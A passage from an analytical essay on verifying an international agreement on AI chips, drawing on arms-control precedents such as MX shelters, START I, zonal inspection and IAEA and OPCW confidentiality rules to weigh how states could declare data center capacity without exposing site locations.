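Fetter and Garwin's own example looks more hopeful. They imagine 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area and inspections that each cover 1 percent of it, with a 20 percent chance of spotting any given missile in the part searched. Each inspection therefore has a 0.2 percent chance of finding any particular missile. Four inspections a year for two years give 800 such chances across the 100 missiles, so the chance of discovering the violation is 1 − 0.998<sup>800</sup>, or about 80 percent.

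The odds are good because inspectors have a hundred separate objects to find. But a hidden data center is a single object, however many chips it holds. If inspectors searched eight randomly chosen areas, each covering 1 percent of State A's territory, they would have about an 8 percent chance of searching the area that contains it, even if they recognized every data center they came across.

Tagging also requires inspectors to see chips, which is difficult when the declaration is meant to withhold their locations. State A could offer to bring randomly chosen chips to a neutral building. But if the inspectorate requests a chip by serial number and it arrives with its tag, the inspectorate learns only that this declared chip exists. To find an untagged chip, inspectors have to look somewhere State A did not prepare.

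Inspectors could check tags at choke points, which most items must pass through. For missiles, Fetter and Garwin suggest assembly plants and repair depots. For chips, the equivalents would be fabrication plants, ports, repair workshops and the disposal plant, none of which reveals where the chips run. Such checks would not uncover a hidden stockpile, as Fetter and Garwin concede for missiles, but its owner would be unable to use the declared supply chain and would need a separate, covert system for deliveries and repairs.

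That burden is heavier for missiles than for chips, because a country that wants to rely on its secret missiles has to test them, and satellites can easily detect the tests. An operator can test chips indoors and leave broken ones in the rack. Tagging at choke points would therefore make it harder to build up a hidden cluster, but would do less to stop State A from running one it already had.

Fetter and Garwin expect a cheating state to delay or refuse an inspection rather than let inspectors find an untagged weapon. Other states would then have to decide how to interpret the refusal. Fetter and Garwin worry that tagging could make this decision harder, because the world might come to accept only a missing tag as proof of a violation.

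### The MX missile shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a plan meant to prove how many MX missiles the United States had deployed while hiding where they were. The United States wanted to deploy 200 of the missiles, with ten nuclear warheads each, and feared that a Soviet first strike would destroy them in ordinary silos. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, describes the plan in detail. The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, in 200 clusters of 23. Each cluster would hold one missile and 22 decoys, and a truck would shuffle them among the shelters. Even if the Soviet Union knew where every shelter was, it would have to target all 4,600 to attack the 200 missiles. Each missile could be in any of 23 shelters, which amounts to about 4.5 bits of uncertainty about its location.

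The Soviet Union also had to be able to count the missiles, because SALT II, a treaty the two countries had signed but not ratified, limited their number. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the counting arrangements in 1981. Workers would assemble the missiles in a separate area in view of satellites. A transporter would carry them to the clusters on a strengthened road, and barriers would seal off each cluster so that nobody could add a missile without leaving a visible trace. The Air Force also planned two ports in the roof of every shelter. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and uncover the ports so that satellites could see inside.

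GAO concluded that controlling assembly and delivery should be enough to prevent secret additions, and that some of the other features, especially the roof ports, appeared unnecessary. The Air Force put the cost of the additional features at about $1 billion.

Counting at the assembly area carries over well to AI chips. Monitors could count chips as they leave a fabrication plant or enter State A, without following them to a data center. Unlike a chip count, however, the MX count could start at zero, because the Air Force had not yet deployed any of the missiles.

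Hiding positions works poorly for data centers compared with mobile weapons. Fetter and Garwin point out that if a weapon moves at random, some knowledge of its past positions does not endanger it later. A data center is tied to its power lines, so anyone who learns its location can still find it there later.

Convincing decoys would also be hard to build. OTA judged that making missiles and decoys indistinguishable would amount to developing a new technology. A decoy might need metal distributed like the missile's to defeat metal detectors, and OTA expected that some doubts could remain even after testing. A convincing decoy for one of State A's 250,000-chip sites would have to draw about 250 megawatts around the clock and give it off as heat. Surrounding one such site with 22 decoys, as in an MX cluster, would waste 5.5 gigawatts.

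However, if the six sites in region 5 have the same network equipment and draw similar amounts of power, State A could move a training run from one to another without changing the national total, and a rival could not be sure which site to hit. But six is a small number of candidates. OTA estimated that the Soviet Union could have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads available against MX by 1990, and that keeping 100 missiles safe from 7,000 warheads would take about 8,250 shelters instead of 4,600.

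*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, the OTA study's chapter on treaties, also warns that a network of spare shelters, trucks and maintenance crews would make it easy to deploy extra missiles, which could be especially hard to detect once deployed. Fixed silos are easy to count because they take a long time to build and satellites can watch the construction. OTA worried that the Soviet Union might copy the shelter system. State A would invite the same suspicion if it built empty, fully powered halls to confuse attackers, since each would be ready to receive undeclared chips.

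President Reagan canceled the shelter plan in October 1981, so nobody found out whether the concealment would have worked.

### What successive totals give away

A series of national totals can reveal a lot about individual sites, even though a single total reveals little. Suppose State A reports 2,000,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter and 2,250,000 in the next, while satellites show one new campus opening. If nothing else has changed, a rival can subtract to learn that the campus holds 250,000. From the cooling equipment alone, it might have estimated anything from 175,000 to 325,000. A rival can also use the totals to assess the damage from an attack. If it strikes a site holding 100,000 and the next total is 60,000 lower, with no other changes, it can work out that 40,000 survived. Regional subtotals would make these inferences easier.

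Daley argues more broadly that a sequence of aggregate reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Even a narrow report, combined with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and supply-chain movements, can become evidence of when a state will finish its models or how fast it could mobilize. His examples mostly concern how states use chips. Chip holdings change more slowly, so a quarterly count of them should reveal less. But a rival can keep every report and reanalyze it years later with better AI systems, and Daley argues that states have to allow for this when deciding what to disclose.

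State A could instead publish a less precise figure. The table shows what a rival could infer about the new campus under several rules for reducing precision, and how much capacity State A could add to its original 2,000,000 before the published figure changed.

| Published figure | Before | After | Inferred size of new campus | Room for unreported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2,000,000 | 2,250,000 | 250,000 | none |
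| Rounded to nearest 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,300,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Rounded to nearest 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 | anything up to 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Band | 1 to 3 million | 1 to 3 million | almost nothing | 1,000,000 |

Rounding to the nearest 100,000 already removes most of the exposure in this example, because it leaves the rival with a range about as wide as the one from its own satellite estimate. Rounding to the nearest 500,000 makes the declaration much harder to check. Combined with the 200,000 uncertainty in the supply estimate, it would let State A hide up to 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than four sites of 100,000.

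A rounded figure can also reveal the approximate true total when that total crosses a rounding boundary. If State A opens a site of 20,000 and the published figure jumps from 2,000,000 to 2,500,000, a rival that saw the site open knows that the true total is now between 2,250,000 and 2,270,000.

Adding a random error to each report would be a poor alternative. If State A's holdings stayed constant for sixteen quarters, a rival could average the reports, and a typical error of 100,000 would shrink to 25,000. Using the same secret error every time would prevent this, but the rival could then subtract one quarter's report from the next to find the exact change in holdings. Either way, State A would knowingly submit false numbers, and inspectors could no longer treat a discrepancy as evidence of cheating.

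It would probably be better for State A to count chips when they cross the border instead of when a campus switches them on. The total would then combine deliveries for several sites and rise gradually, so a rival would find it harder to match an increase to a particular building, unless one campus accounted for most of the imports. Tag checks at ports would produce a count of imported chips anyway.

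The acceptable amount of blurring depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps each state's holdings at 3,000,000, State A only has to show that it is below the cap, so a band ending at 3,000,000 is precise enough. If the agreement requires states to account for the work of every chip, as the MIRI draft comes close to doing, the band is too imprecise, because inspectors would not know how many chips they had to account for. A cryptographic proof could show that hidden site entries add up to an exact declared total, but it could not show that State A had entered every site.

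Daley recommends testing in advance how much a reporting system reveals when rivals query it repeatedly and combine the answers with other data. He also wants limits on how long anyone keeps the information, but these would be hard to enforce on governments that had received the totals. He warns of a cycle in which a state that fears such inferences discloses less, and other states become less certain that it is complying and demand more access, renewing the first state's fear. A national total alone prompts this demand from the start, because a checker who knows that 200,000 H100-equivalents could be missing anywhere in State A will want at least to know how many chips each part of the country is supposed to hold.

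## Declaring regions instead of coordinates

State A could meet that demand by declaring the total computing power in each of its five regions while withholding the thirty addresses. A checker would then have five numbers to test instead of one. How much the declaration helps a rival depends mostly on how similar the sites within each region are, and much less on how large the regions are.

### Building a regional declaration

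The ministry would collect the same reports from operators as for a national total, but publish a total for each region. Provinces would be convenient regions because their boundaries are well known. Regions that follow the electricity grid would be more useful to a checker, since grid operators meter the power flowing between their areas.

The agreement should fix the regions' boundaries before the first declaration and make them hard to change. If State A moved a district with a single data center from region 1 to region 2, a rival could subtract the old figures from the new ones and learn that site's exact capacity.

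Each line must give the region's capacity. It could also give the number of sites in each size band, using bands of 10,000 to 50,000, 50,000 to 200,000, and above 200,000 H100-equivalents.

| Part of the line | Region 1 | Region 5 | What it tells a rival with satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 350,000 | 600,000 | an upper limit on the size of any one site |
| Number of sites | 6 | 6 | whether its own search has missed any |
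| Sites by size band | five in the lowest band, one in the highest | six in the middle band | a tighter estimate of region 1's largest site |

The bands reveal fairly little about the large site in region 1. The region's five small sites must hold between 50,000 and 250,000 in total, which leaves 100,000 to 300,000 for the large one. Its band rules out anything below 200,000, so the rival can narrow the range to between 200,000 and 300,000. From cooling equipment alone, the rival might have estimated 175,000 to 325,000.

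Declaring the number of sites can be more dangerous. A rival that has found five data centers in region 5 and reads in the declaration that there are six will keep looking, and it knows roughly how big the missing one is. The agreement also has to define a site, because otherwise State A could report one campus of five buildings as five sites, or claim that two distant buildings joined by a cable are one.

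### Why area alone does not hide a site

Suppose each region covers 125,000 square kilometers, slightly less than England. A rival can still search an area that large with satellites. In region 1, it sees one campus that needs about 250 megawatts, along with five much smaller sites. Declaring "Region 1: 350,000" then identifies the campus almost as well as an address would, because no other visible site could hold most of that capacity.

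Region 5 is just as large, but its six sites are equal, so the declaration leaves a rival with six candidates.

Rounding a site's coordinates protects it even less than naming a large region. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) describe a grid with a resolution of one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree), which they say existing arms control agreements use for coordinates. In North Korea, their example, each cell is about 1.15 miles north to south and 0.89 miles east to west. Any large data center in a cell that size will show up in a single satellite picture. Rounding would hinder only an attacker that aimed a missile at the declared point without checking a picture first.

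Far coarser rounding would not help much either. Six sites in 125,000 square kilometers average one per about 21,000 square kilometers, the area of a square 144 kilometers on each side. State A would have to round to about 144 kilometers before an average cell contained one of its sites. For an average cell to contain all six, State A would have to round to more than twice that distance, which would make the cell as big as the region.

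State A would do better to choose boundaries that put similar sites together. If it merged regions 1 to 4, the new region would hold 1,400,000 H100-equivalents in four giant campuses and twenty small sites. A rival looking for a training run would have four equally attractive candidates instead of one, and there would be a small chance that the run was at one of the small sites. The merger adds two bits of uncertainty by the measure of exposure used earlier.

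The merger does not help against a rival that can attack all four campuses. It also makes the declaration harder to check, because the new region covers four-fifths of State A's territory and its entry is close to a national total.

### Cross-checking a region by satellite and power records

Regional figures help an outside checker because its estimates cover fewer buildings, which makes the errors smaller. The checker can also compare the number of data centers it sees with the number declared.

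If satellite analysts can estimate each site's capacity to within 30 percent, and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 170,000 H100-equivalents for all thirty sites and about 75,000 for region 1 or region 5 alone. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents in either region would therefore be smaller than the national uncertainty but larger than the regional one. The inspectorate would know which region to examine, though the discrepancy would not prove cheating.

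A hidden site of 20,000 is too small for this comparison to reveal in any region, but counting sites is more promising. Scher and colleagues estimate that data centers of that size are probably fairly easy to find, so an analyst who finds seven in region 1 has a reason to question a declaration of six. If the declaration gave only a national total and no site count, the analyst could check it only against the capacity estimate.

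State A can easily reply, though, that the seventh building is a cryptocurrency mine. The analyst cannot ask which six buildings State A meant without asking for the addresses the declaration withholds, so a dispute over a count quickly leads to a request for an inspection.

Power records are best at revealing large omissions. Region 1's declared chips should draw about 350 megawatts, and a hidden site with 20,000 chips would add 20 megawatts, but a steel mill adding a night shift could account for that difference. An extra 100 megawatts running day and night would be harder to explain, especially if the region's boundaries follow the grid and the checker can see power flows between regions. State A's utilities could still falsify the meter readings. Satellite images of new transmission lines and substations are a useful check on the records, but they show how much power the lines could carry,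 not how much they do carry.

Sales records tend to name buyers rather than buildings, so outsiders can use them to check only the sum of the five lines. State A could therefore declare the right national total but assign chips to the wrong regions, and outsiders would have only satellites and power records to detect the error.

### Letting the other side choose a zone

The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reports a 1961 talk in which Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed that each country spread its arms over ten equal territories. The other country would pick one, and everything in it would be disarmed under full control. Because neither side would know which territory the other would pick, neither could gain by putting its best weapons in a favorite one.

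Sohn wanted to resolve a dispute over the timing of inspection. The Soviet Union insisted that inspection grow only in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10 percent cut in arms would bring 10 percent of full inspection. Disarming and inspecting one territory in ten would meet that condition.

The United States proposed a related scheme in an outline treaty in April 1962. It appears in Stevenson (1962), in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, the text that the American ambassador circulated at the United Nations. In this version the chosen zone is opened to inspection, while the arms cuts themselves apply to the whole country. The procedure has five steps:

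1. Each state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
2. At the start of each step of disarmament, it declares the total arms, forces and restricted activities in each zone, without exact locations.
3. Other states choose a zone to inspect.
4. The inspected state then declares the exact location of everything in that zone, and inspectors search it from the air and on the ground with unimpeded access.
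5. The zone stays open to further inspection while inspectors move on to others, until they have covered the whole country.

For State A, the regional declaration would be the second step. If the other side chose region 5, State A would hand over the six addresses there and keep the other 24 secret. Inspectors would check that the six sites held 600,000 H100-equivalents and that the region contained no seventh site. They would not need suspicion or a tip to search a particular building, as they would for a challenge inspection.

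American officials presented the plan as a concession to secrecy. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on talks in Moscow in July 1962, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he could not understand why the Soviet Union had not seriously considered it. Khrushchev kept returning to the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down two years earlier. The disarmament talks never produced a treaty, so nobody tried the plan.

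### The odds of opening the right zone

Suppose a country has 20 zones and is breaking the rules in 2 of them. Inspectors choose 4 at random and always find a violation in a zone they open. The chance that all 4 are clean is

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) ≈ 0.63

so the chance of detection is about 37 percent. Because zones stay open, the odds improve with each round, provided that the violations stay where they are.

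| Zones opened so far (of 20) | Violation in 1 zone | Violations in 2 zones | Violations in 5 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 37% | 72% |
| 8 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| 12 | 60% | 85% | over 99% |
| 16 | 80% | 97% | 100% |

A cheat should therefore put everything in one zone. With chips, however, one hidden cluster of 50,000 is easier to see from above than five of 10,000, so satellites complement zonal inspection, which is more likely to catch chips spread across several zones.

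With five regions, State A would face a 20 percent chance of losing a single hidden site in the first round. More regions would not lower that chance if inspectors opened the same share of them each round. Smaller regions would expose fewer sites per round, but each would contain fewer candidates, and declaring a region with one data center would reveal its location before inspectors chose that region.

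The 1962 plan has two weaknesses as a way to protect data centers. First, a rival that chooses the zone can pick it for the targets it contains instead of the violations it might hide. Region 5 would be an obvious choice for a rival interested in the training run there. Drawing lots would prevent this, but inspectors could then no longer follow up a suspicion. Second, an army can rearrange its forces after inspectors leave a zone, but the six addresses in region 5 would stay known once revealed, and after five rounds the rival would have all thirty addresses.

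The 1962 outline also kept locations secret only for arms and forces. It required each state to declare the nature and location of all its production and testing facilities from the start, and to list every plant that could make nuclear material by name, location and capacity. A data center is more like those plants than like a tank division, since it is a fixed facility where a restricted activity takes place. Applying zones to data centers would therefore give them a secrecy that the outline reserved for arms and forces.

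### Moving the chips, or only the work

Zonal inspection fails if the inspected country can move things out of a zone after it is chosen but before it is searched. The outline called for arrangements to guard against undeclared movement into or out of a chosen zone, which would have been expensive. The US State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, which examined how to inspect a country one zone at a time, found that watching transport would require by far the most inspectors and account for most of the personnel costs.

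Chips are easy to transport. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s would fit in about thirty trucks, with eight chips to a server, four servers to a rack and twenty racks to a truck. Technicians would need more than a night to disconnect everything, but the trucks could then cross a regional boundary in one night. The move would leave behind an empty hall with a large power connection and cooling plant, which inspectors would find suspicious. The agreement could guard against such moves by freezing all chip shipments between regions before each choice. Tags could also record each chip's region, so a region 1 chip found in region 2 would be a violation.

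Stopping State A from moving only the work is much harder. To continue a prohibited training run elsewhere, its engineers need to copy the partly trained model to another data center. Copying ten terabytes would take about 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Inspectors arriving in the chosen region would find the right number of chips, all doing permitted work. They would need tamper-proof records of past activity to learn what the chips had been doing the day before.

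A run can also be spread across several regions. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. If State A divided a prohibited run equally among its five regions, inspectors in any one region would see only a fifth of it, which might be below the legal limit.

One possible countermeasure limits the network instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a finished model produces for users, but not the far larger exchanges between chips during training. Such limits would make it inefficient to spread a run over several regions. They would also prevent permitted training runs too large for a single group, so State A could accept them only at sites that serve finished models.

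Zones therefore suit a limit on how many chips a state owns better than a limit on what it does with them.

### START I and mobile missiles

START I, a treaty that was in force, used areas for intercontinental missiles on trucks, which move around so that an enemy cannot target them. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each side had to base these launchers in restricted areas of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. Every restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, the size assumed above for State A's regions.

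Launchers could leave a restricted area for routine movements, but they could leave the deployment area only to relocate or in an operational dispersal, when a side scatters its forces. A relocation had to end within 25 days. No more than 15 percent of the launchers, or five if that was more, could be away from their restricted areas for relocation at once. The treaty allowed each side to conceal launchers within deployment areas, although it banned most other concealment from satellites.

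The two sides declared coordinates as well as areas. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, which set out what they had to report to each other, a notice of changes in the data had to include the coordinates of the facilities and deployment areas concerned. Each side therefore knew where the other's launchers were based, and became uncertain of their location only when they left the base. A deployment area could be up to 25,000 times as large as a restricted area.

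The two sides could also check the number of launchers in the restricted areas. Either side could ask the other to display the launchers at chosen areas in the open, with the shelter roofs drawn back. The display had to begin within 12 hours, which left little time to bring in missing launchers or hide extra ones. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, and inspectors could continuously monitor the factories that made the missiles.

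These arrangements were safe for launchers because launchers can move, and data centers can't. A launcher displayed to a satellite can be somewhere else the next day, so its owner loses little by proving that it exists. State A could move a training run among the six sites in region 5, but it couldn't move the sites. It also couldn't display its chips to satellites, because opening a roof would reveal the racks but not how many chips they held or whether the chips worked. START I is therefore a good precedent for limiting movement between areas and for counting items at the factory, but a poor one for relying on a declared area to keep a building's location secret.

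### Confirming a chip's region by signal timing

Inspectors might be able to confirm that a chip is in its declared region without learning its address. Brass and Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), propose doing this with signal delays. Their main concern was export control, where a seller wants to know that a chip has not ended up in a forbidden country.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

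maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometers away through optical fiber, where light travels at roughly 200,000 kilometers per second. A cheating operator might use a radio link, whose signals travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector would allow for 750 kilometers. The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, because an operator cannot make the chip look closer than it is. It cannot prove that a chip is far from a landmark, because the operator can delay the reply.

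That precision is enough for a large country but not for one of State A's regions. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometers covers about 785,000 square kilometers, more than all five regions together. A circular region of 125,000 square kilometers has a radius of only 200 kilometers. To prove that a chip is inside it, a landmark at the center must receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, assuming that signals could travel at the speed of light. Even with perfectly straight fiber, a chip in the region can meet that deadline only if it is within about 133 kilometers of the center. Bends in the cable, delays in network equipment, and the time the chip takes to sign would reduce that distance further.

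More landmarks in each region would help, but a landmark next to a data center gives away the data center's location. A rival that can compare delays from several landmarks can also narrow down where a chip is. State A could spread the landmarks evenly and send all replies through a gateway beside each landmark. The gateway would hold every reply until just before the deadline, so that the delay showed only that the chip had passed.

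An extracted key would defeat this test, just as it would defeat a tag. State A could leave a small device with the key in region 1, where it would answer the landmark on time, and run the chip in region 4 or abroad. For a cluster of 20,000 chips, it would have to extract 20,000 keys, which would be difficult if each one required laboratory work but fairly easy if a software flaw exposed them all. For older chips, Scher and Thiergart mention adding a second processor that does the signing. Inspectors would then also have to make sure that nobody separates this processor from the chip.

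Commercial location checks are recent and less demanding. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The software was optional, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. It can help honest customers look after their equipment, but smugglers will not install it. State A would also hesitate to let an American company's servers track its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips.

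Even a perfect timing check covers only the chips that respond to it, and an undeclared cluster would not respond. Inspectors still have to enter buildings to find such a cluster or to count the chips behind the responses, so someone outside State A's government must have the buildings' addresses.

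## Giving site details only to an inspectorate

State A could send its thirty addresses only to the inspectorate. Inspectors could then visit every site and count its chips, as they could with a full register, while rival governments received only the inspectorate's findings. The sites' safety would depend on the inspectorate keeping the addresses secret, and rivals would have to accept findings they could not check themselves.

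### Who can read the details

Operators report to State A's ministry, as they would for a national total. The ministry's combined register is the first place where a single theft would yield all thirty entries. The ministry sends the entries to the inspectorate's registry, where analysts look for inconsistencies and choose sites to visit. An inspection team needs only the entry for the site it is about to visit.

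| Holder | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | one site's entry and full building plans | site managers and some contractors |
| State A's ministry | all 30 entries | the officials who compile them |
| Inspectorate's registry | addresses, capacities and serial numbers for all 30 sites | analysts who need them for their work |
| Inspection team | one site's entry, with plans to read during the visit | the visiting inspectors |
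| Governing council and other states | a finding on whether State A complied | every member government |

States have accepted similar arrangements before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that nearly every state has agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are. Many gave this information to an international inspectorate whose rules restrict what it may pass on.

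### What the nuclear and chemical inspectorates may pass on

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to report each facility's location, purpose, nominal capacity and general layout. Paragraph 5 forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, organization or person. The exceptions are staff who need the information for their work and the agency's Board of Governors, which may receive specific information when the agency's duties require it.

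The second exception matters because governments sit on the Board. If an AI agreement had the same clause, a rival with a council seat could receive details of State A's sites. State A would want a stricter rule that let the council see only findings, unless it had to settle a dispute about a particular building.

The inspectorate for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), shares much more. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires OPCW staff to routinely pass each state's initial and annual declarations to the other member states, so that all of them can judge whether the others comply. A state can mark its declaration as highly sensitive, but the other states still receive it. If an AI agreement copied this rule, every rival would receive State A's site entries, even if State A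 had marked them as highly sensitive.

This is a problem for the proposal in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, to model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. State A could accept that model if the agreement replaced the OPCW's circulation rule with something closer to paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153. The OPCW's rules for handling documents inside its own offices are more useful to State A than INFCIRC/153's, because they are far more detailed.

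### Rules for handling a site entry

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) classifies information as restricted if its disclosure would harm a state's interests, protected if disclosure would cause substantial damage, and highly protected if it would cause serious damage. The state that supplies a document chooses its level, which lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit. State A might mark its number of sites as restricted, its addresses and chip counts as protected, and its cooling plans and training schedules as highly protected.

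A document's level determines how staff must store and handle it. A person may open it only if their duties require the information ("need to know"), whatever their seniority. A manager must authorize access to highly protected material in writing, case by case.

The most sensitive documents don't have to leave the site. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on the state's own premises, as long as the information remains available for re-examination. The OPCW annex similarly lets a facility keep photographs and plans locked up. If State A kept each site's cooling and power plans in a safe in the building, inspectors could read them during a visit, but a thief who copied the inspectorate's whole register would not get them. An operator could alter a plan between visits, so inspectors would want to seal it in a tamper-evident container before leaving.

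State A could also influence who reads its file. The IAEA needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Board considers the matter. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before it clears any employee, including office staff, to read confidential information about that state. If an agreement included both rules, State A could object to a rival's former intelligence officer. But it could also use the rules to keep out the most capable inspectors, so the agreement would need some limit on refusals.

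The OPCW keeps a record of every time an employee opens a confidential file. Daley would go further and give the inspected state auditable evidence of how the inspectorate handled its information, because he does not consider "trust the inspector" a security architecture. The inspectorate could send State A a copy of the access log for State A's own entries. It would have to wait until after any inspection its analysts were planning, since a burst of access to one entry would warn State A of the visit.

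An access log records that an analyst opened an entry, but it can't show whether she later wrote down the coordinates from memory at home. Wiring plans for thirty cooling systems are much harder to memorize than thirty pairs of coordinates, which is another reason to keep the plans on site.

State A would have little recourse after a leak. The OPCW's director-general can discipline an employee and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity from prosecution. But the organization is not liable under the annex for a breach by its staff. If an AI inspectorate had the same rule and a rival used a leaked cooling plan to destroy a data center, State A could not claim compensation from the inspectorate.

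### American intelligence and the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs and to help the IAEA do the same with the nuclear program. More than 7,000 inspectors served on it over seven years (Weiner 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*). UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence, and the United States was its main supplier of surveillance technology.

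The US government admitted part of what followed. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors and called it a byproduct of the inspections. The government also confirmed press reports of an operation called Shake the Tree, in which commercial scanners intercepted the short-range radio that Iraq used to coordinate its concealment. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation.

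A second operation remains an allegation. Gellman (1999), relying on anonymous officials and documents, reported that American agents had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's own monitoring system. The system covered more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras and recorded their electricity use. From 1996 a chain of radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman wrote that the technicians who built the relays, on loan from the United States, worked for its intelligence services, and that the antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM for most of that period, did not believe it. He said that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged gathering intelligence in support of UNSCOM,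 but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed.

The claim closest to State A's worry came from William Arkin, an independent defense analyst. He claimed in the Washington Post that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them during four days of American and British air strikes in December 1998. He drew on the target list and on exchanges with almost a dozen officers and analysts. By his count, 49 of the 100 targets belonged to the regime's leadership and security apparatus, and only 13 were connected with banned weapons. The Arms Control Association noted similar press reports, which drew on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, but no official finding confirmed them.

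If Arkin is right, the inspections provided more than addresses. He writes that the American commander would bomb only sites that planners had identified with high certainty, and inspections produce that kind of certainty. UNSCOM had cameras at all the suspected missile plants on the list and had cataloged equipment that Iraq could not replace. A register of State A's transformers and chillers would help an attacker in the same way.

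Rules for locked cabinets and access logs would have done little about this, because the inspectorate employed people who still answered to their governments. A senior American official told reporters that Americans who served on UNSCOM teams were debriefed afterwards. The State Department's spokesman argued that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary, but a rival would have just as much reason to debrief its nationals after a voluntary inspection.

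In 1999, a UN panel recommended that the inspectorate for Iraq hire its own staff wherever possible instead of borrowing experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An AI inspectorate would find this hard to afford. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the inspectorate could not match those salaries, it would be tempted to borrow engineers from the governments and companies with the most to gain from State A's secrets.

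### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel and of giving the attackers a pretext. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the claim that its reporting had led to the war. No independent investigation has confirmed that the agency leaked anything.

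The attackers did not need a leak to find the main enrichment plants. An Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders had announced the existence of Fordow in 2009. The agency might still have known details of the interiors that an attacker wanted, but outsiders can't easily test the separate accusation that those details leaked, because the agency's files are confidential.

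The suspicion alone damaged the inspections. When the bombing began, Iran told the agency that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and material, and Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and inspectors left the country in early July. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on steps to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement in November after the Board demanded information about its enriched uranium.

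State A could face the same conflict under the MIRI draft, which requires 14 days' notice before a state moves any AI chips. If a rival bombed one of the six sites in region 5, State A would want to move chips out of the other five without telling anyone where they had gone, just when the inspectorate most needed to know. An agreement could allow a state under attack to report such moves later, with tags and sealed trucks used to track the chips in the meantime.

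### The UN's list of protected sites in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, aid organizations volunteered the coordinates of hospitals and other civilian sites to the UN's humanitarian office, which passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that their forces could avoid the sites. Attackers struck some of the listed hospitals anyway. A UN board of inquiry concluded in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out several of the attacks it examined in the northwest. Russia withdrew from the arrangement that June.

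This list was meant to reach the warring parties, so nobody had to leak it. The attacks show that giving a military the coordinates of a protected site does not protect it when that military, or an ally it shares them with, is willing to attack. A promise by State A's rivals not to attack declared data centers would therefore be a poor reason to send them the addresses. The attacks don't prove that anyone used the list to choose targets, because a working hospital is easy to find from the air or by asking local people.

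### The odds of a leak

The cases provide no rate at which inspectors leak, but an invented one can show how the risk grows. Suppose 50 people can read State A's file and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.22

or about 22 percent. Over ten years it is 92 percent.

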